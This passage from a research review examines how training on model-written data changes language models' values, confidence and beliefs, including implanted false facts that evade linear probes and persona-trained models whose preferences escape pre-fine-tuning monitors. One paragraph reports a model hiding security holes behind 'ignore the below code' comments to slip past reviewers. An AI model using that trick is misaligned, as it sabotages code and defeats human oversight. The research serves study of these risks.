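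None of these studies fine-tuned one copy of a model on people's answers to questions about values and another on a model's answers to the same questions. Adding a third copy, trained on model-written answers selected to match the human mix of opinions, would help explain any difference between the first two. For example, if 45% of the human answers supported a policy, 35% opposed it and 20% were neutral, while 72% of the model's answers were neutral, researchers would select model-written answers in the human proportions. If the third copy's opinions resembled those of the copy trained on human answers, the mix of opinions would explain the difference. Otherwise, something else about model-written text would have to matter, such as its wording or a hidden signal.

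The mix of opinions may well be the most important practical difference between human-written and model-written data. People in a large group usually disagree, and a model trained on their answers can learn the range of views. A single model that answers every question tends to repeat the same stance, even across thousands of examples. Human data from a narrow group would have the same weakness. Prompting several models to argue for different positions could reduce it.

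### What counts as distortion?

Calling a change in values a distortion requires saying what the undistorted values would have been. Calibration has an obvious standard, because confidence should match accuracy, but no similar measurement shows how often a model should support immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues measure "drift" from the starting model, which is one possible baseline. It works well for detecting change, but if every change from it counted as a distortion, teaching a model not to blackmail people would count as one too. A pretrained model's answers reflect whatever its web text contained, and there is no special reason to protect them.

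The human-written training data provide another baseline, and the choice of baseline affects how a result is interpreted. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 only on articles from centrist outlets, then ran the usual loop while keeping 10% of the real articles in each round. The share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, which they describe as amplified bias. This can look like a distortion when compared with an even balance of left, right and centre, but it can also look like more faithful learning, because the model was moving towards its entirely centrist human data.

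A third option is the range of views in some population, but a developer would have to choose the population and decide whether the model should state the majority's view or reflect the disagreement. Having the model decline to take sides on every question is also a choice, because it treats every question as open.

Finally, one can compare the model with its developer's intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models' values and behaviour, and the fall in blackmail is a correction by that standard. Outsiders can criticise written intentions and test a model against them. But these intentions aren't independent of synthetic data, since the constitution lists several Claude models among its contributors. A model can also match its developer's intentions and still have bad values. Maiya and colleagues set out to train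 a malicious persona and succeeded, but few people would call the result undistorted.

"Distortion" is therefore most useful as a word for a gap between what a developer meant to teach and what the model learned. WildChat's effect on political answers is an example if the developer only wanted a model that follows instructions. A side effect in Maiya and colleagues' work is another. They report that their benevolent personas left general abilities almost unchanged, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing.

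Anthropic's models show another such gap. After training on the documents about Claude's values, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character it has learned about, which raises the question of how deeply such training affects the model.

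## Do the shifts reach the model's internal states, or only what it says?

Some shifts reach the model's internal states. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents can change how a model represents a plausible false claim, as well as how it answers questions about it. For confidence, however, a model's internal states can contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the number it gives. A student model, trained on another model's outputs, learns to give whichever of the two estimates its training data contain. There is less evidence on preferences, and the results conflict.

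### What a probe can show

For every token it handles, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its hidden activations, in one layer after another. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these activations alone. To build one for confidence, a researcher has a model answer thousands of questions, records the activations $h$ just before each answer, and marks the answers right or wrong. A linear probe then computes

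$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The researcher chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If $p$ also works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the model is right. For the coat question, the probe might give 0.60 while the model states 95%.

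A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information it detects. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether that information affects the output or is a by-product. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represent the entropy of its own predictions. The researchers shifted the activations along the direction that represents entropy, covering a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy, like the bit). The actual entropy of the output moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. Shifting the activations along a different direction, which represents surprise, changed the output's entropy by about as much as expected.

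A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property. If a model is usually right about film stars and wrong about minor rivers, a probe could predict its accuracy by detecting the topic. Testing the probe on new topics reduces this risk. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that only a more complex classifier can find.

### Uncertainty that a model represents but does not report

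*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. The probe reads the activations at the point between the model's reasoning and its answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On three other factual tests, the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078 for the probe and between 0.436 and 0.661 for stated confidence.

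The probe had an unfair advantage, because it learned its scale from answers marked right or wrong. Recalibrating the stated numbers on marked TriviaQA answers lowered their ECE on that test to 0.013, but the correction carried over badly to the other tests, where ECE averaged 0.274. The probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.948 against 0.825 for the stated numbers. Recalibration did not change the 0.825, so the activations contain information that the stated numbers lack.

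The researchers then used the probe to label training data, much as Brown and Russell used one to teach a small classifier. Qwen3-14B answered TriviaQA questions, and the researchers replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score. For example, it wrongly named York as the first European City of Culture in the UK with a confidence of 85, which became 66. Another model then checked that the wording of each answer suited its new number. The researchers trained one student on these answers and, for comparison, a second on answers that kept their original numbers. Both students started from the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B.

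| Model | ECE on TriviaQA | Average ECE on three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Student trained on the original numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Student trained on the probe's scores | 0.033 | 0.129 |
| The same, with extra weight on the confidence tokens in the loss | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The three students were almost equally accurate, at about 75% on TriviaQA and 28% on the other tests. The labels therefore changed how confident the students were without changing how often they were right.

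To measure which label each student came to resemble, Xi and colleagues also correlated the student's stated confidence on each question with the probe's score and with the original model's stated confidence.

| Test | Student of the probe: correlation with probe | With original stated confidence | Student of stated confidence: correlation with probe | With original stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
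| TriviaQA | 0.913 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.822 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.895 | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.803 |
| NQ-open | 0.823 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.725 |
| SimpleQA | 0.762 | 0.494 | 0.468 | 0.757 |

Each student's stated confidence stayed closer to its own training labels than to the other student's, even on the three tests it hadn't trained on. The students differed most where the original model was most overconfident. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where it stated the least confidence, the original model averaged 67.5% but was right only 14.1% of the time. The probe's estimates averaged 19.1%. The student trained on those estimates averaged 29.5%, and the student trained on the original model's stated confidence averaged 75.6%.

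Some overconfidence is therefore a fault in reporting, where the model represents a fairly good estimate of its accuracy but states a different number. A student model trained on its text gets only the stated number, because the better estimate doesn't appear there. Recovering that estimate requires access to the original model's activations and questions with known answers.

The probe's scores also made better labels than the model's success rate over repeated attempts, which is the kind of target CaOPD uses. Although the success rate more accurately reflected how often the model gets a question right, a student trained on it had an ECE of 0.093 on TriviaQA and 0.227 elsewhere. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking of questions because the ranking comes from information the model already represents, whereas some of the variation in success rates has no such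 basis, so the student can only memorise it. Results from two further students support this explanation. A student trained on the probe's ranking with the success rates' values had an ECE of 0.145 outside TriviaQA, compared with 0.233 for one trained on the success rates' ranking with the probe's values. CaOPD updates its target during training, so this isn't a direct test of that method.

Other errors appear in the model's internal states as well as in what it says. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67. The probe is also much better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which of its answers to a single question is right, where its AUROC was only 0.65.

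Xi and colleagues applied the probe to the original model's answers and judged the students by what they stated, so their comparison can't show whether training on overconfident text also damages the internal estimate. If a new probe worked equally well on both students, the damage would be limited to what they report.

### How deep do implanted beliefs go?

The most thorough tests of how deeply training changes a model involve factual claims. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues usually trained a model on about 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. A language model wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, then revised them for consistency. The researchers count a model as believing a claim if it behaves as though the claim is true in a wide range of contexts.

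By that definition, a belief can be partial. After training on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when it saw descriptions of both laws and had to reason about which was true, it chose the correct inverse-square law. It was more likely to keep believing more plausible false claims, such as made-up accounts of recent news, in the same kind of comparison. Telling the model that it had just learned something false weakened its false beliefs only slightly, and further training on mathematics didn't weaken them.

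Wang and colleagues also built a truth probe. They took 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations and subtracted the average activations for the incorrect ones from the average for the correct ones:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

This direction separated true from false statements about cities and the sizes of numbers with 95% accuracy. In the trained models, it classified many of the implanted claims as true and many of the correct statements they replaced as false.

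A model can also act on a claim that it rejects when asked. In one experiment, synthetic documents had taught a model that human reviewers skip any code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", and a system prompt told it to hide security holes in code. The model sometimes added these comments, although it almost always rejected the claim when asked to compare it with the truth. Stating the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments, so this behaviour didn't depend on training.

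The same study also compares synthetic text with real text, which is rare. Wang and colleagues collected real documents about events that happened after the model's training data ended. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on the same number of synthetic tokens. The copy trained on synthetic documents learned about the events roughly as well as the other copy, and sometimes better. So whether a person or a model wrote a text may matter little to whether a model learns a fact from it. The comparison covered only true events and did not measure confidence or preferences.

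Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, made the tests stricter. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared training on synthetic documents with two other methods: a persuasive system prompt and direct edits to selected parameters.

The tests of generality used tasks that involve the false fact only indirectly. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted models and those trained on documents mostly relied on the false facts in such tasks, while the directly edited models mostly did not.

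The researchers had a second model argue against each false fact for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while the models trained on documents kept all but the least plausible ones. Longer reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-32B, trained in the same way, which kept its false beliefs even after about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true, both in models trained on documents and in prompted models. But the prompted models abandoned the same facts under pressure, so this probe result is weak evidence that a model holds a stable belief.

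Slocum and colleagues therefore trained "adversarial" probes to detect any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The true implanted facts serve as a control, because a probe that had only learned to spot synthetic documents would class them as false.

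| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia gave up its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Yes |
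| Obvious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

Training on synthetic documents can thus leave a linear probe unable to distinguish a plausible falsehood from real knowledge. The probe could still distinguish the other facts, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

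Training on many implanted facts may also change how a model treats new claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single training run on documents about many facts, with each document headed by its fact. The aim was to make the model treat any fact in its prompt as if it had learned it in pretraining. This worked nearly as well as training separately on each fact on some tests and less well on others, but belief kept rising as the number of training facts grew.

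In all these experiments, thousands of documents repeated the same claim. Scattered mistakes in ordinary synthetic data are rarely consistent, so they probably affect the model's internal states less deeply. Training on a teacher model that repeats the same misconception in millions of answers would more closely resemble these experiments.

### What would make a preference internal?

In the weakest sense, a model has a preference if it chooses some answers more often than others. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses the word this way, for how a model divides probability among equally valid answers, such as the numbers from 1 to 30. Altering the model's internal activity could change which number it chose, but the paper doesn't establish how training produced the original preferences. A model can often pick 17 without representing it as better than other numbers.

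An internal preference should stay the same when the question is reworded or the options are reordered, and the model's stated preference should match what it chooses when the choice has consequences. Some of the model's activations should also predict the choice and change when the preference changes, and altering those activations should alter the choice.

Preferences often pass some of these tests and fail others. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted, for example, predicted a model's other choices but not the quality of its work. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. This shows that the models did more than memorise answers, but not what changed inside them.

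In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probes did better than a similar probe trained on another model's representation of the task text, so the topic alone doesn't explain their accuracy.

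They also checked whether the probe's score changed when the model's preferences did. By default, Gemma's score was 4.52 points higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When a prompt gave it an evil persona, the score was 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks. The difference reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the model's reply. In Qwen it shrank but didn't reverse.

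For the causal test, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to 99% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same method produced no comparable shift in Qwen, so only Gemma passed all three tests.

These tests used prompts to change the preferences. Gilg and colleagues also studied preferences changed by training, using Llama models that Maiya and colleagues had trained on model-written text to have different personas. A probe trained on the original Llama predicted the choices of all 11 trained models better than the original model's own preferences did. It worked even for a malicious persona whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the original's. The training seems to have changed which tasks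 the model represents as good but kept much of the way it represents a task as good. The comparison is somewhat biased in the probe's favor, because the researchers report its best layer for each persona. They also didn't test whether changing these activations would change the trained models' choices.

In a second experiment, probes showed almost no transfer between the original and fine-tuned models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 model-written examples, half of them in the voice of a sadist. The trained model picked the harmful task 78% of the time. A probe trained on the original model had a correlation of only −0.10 with the new model's preferences, and a probe trained on the new model had one of 0.05 with the original's. Each probe worked well on its own model, with correlations of 0.94 for the original and 0.71 for the new one. By contrast, correlations between different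 prompted personas in Gemma were typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

Fine-tuning may therefore have given Qwen a partly separate representation of its new preferences. This explanation is uncertain, because the study covers one persona, and the researchers kept a sadist prompt in place while measuring the trained model. The two experiments also used models of very different sizes and designs. Even so, a developer who monitors a model with a probe built before fine-tuning can't assume that the probe will detect preferences the model learns afterwards.

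The best causal evidence for a preference learned from synthetic data still comes from Blank and colleagues, who cancelled an internal direction for cats in student models trained on data from a teacher model that preferred cats. But naming a favourite animal is a narrow test, and Hadley and Gultepe's results partly conflict with theirs.

Training may also change whether internal states affect choices. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied activation patterns linked to good and bad states in seven open models. They altered these patterns while a model processed text, then let it choose between options. The alterations affected its choices even when the visible text was identical. This effect was almost absent in a pretrained model and emerged during direct preference optimisation.

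That result is about a stage of training, and it doesn't show whether it matters if a human or a model wrote the preference data. No published experiment appears to have applied these activation tests to matched copies of a model, one trained on human-written answers and the other on model-written ones.
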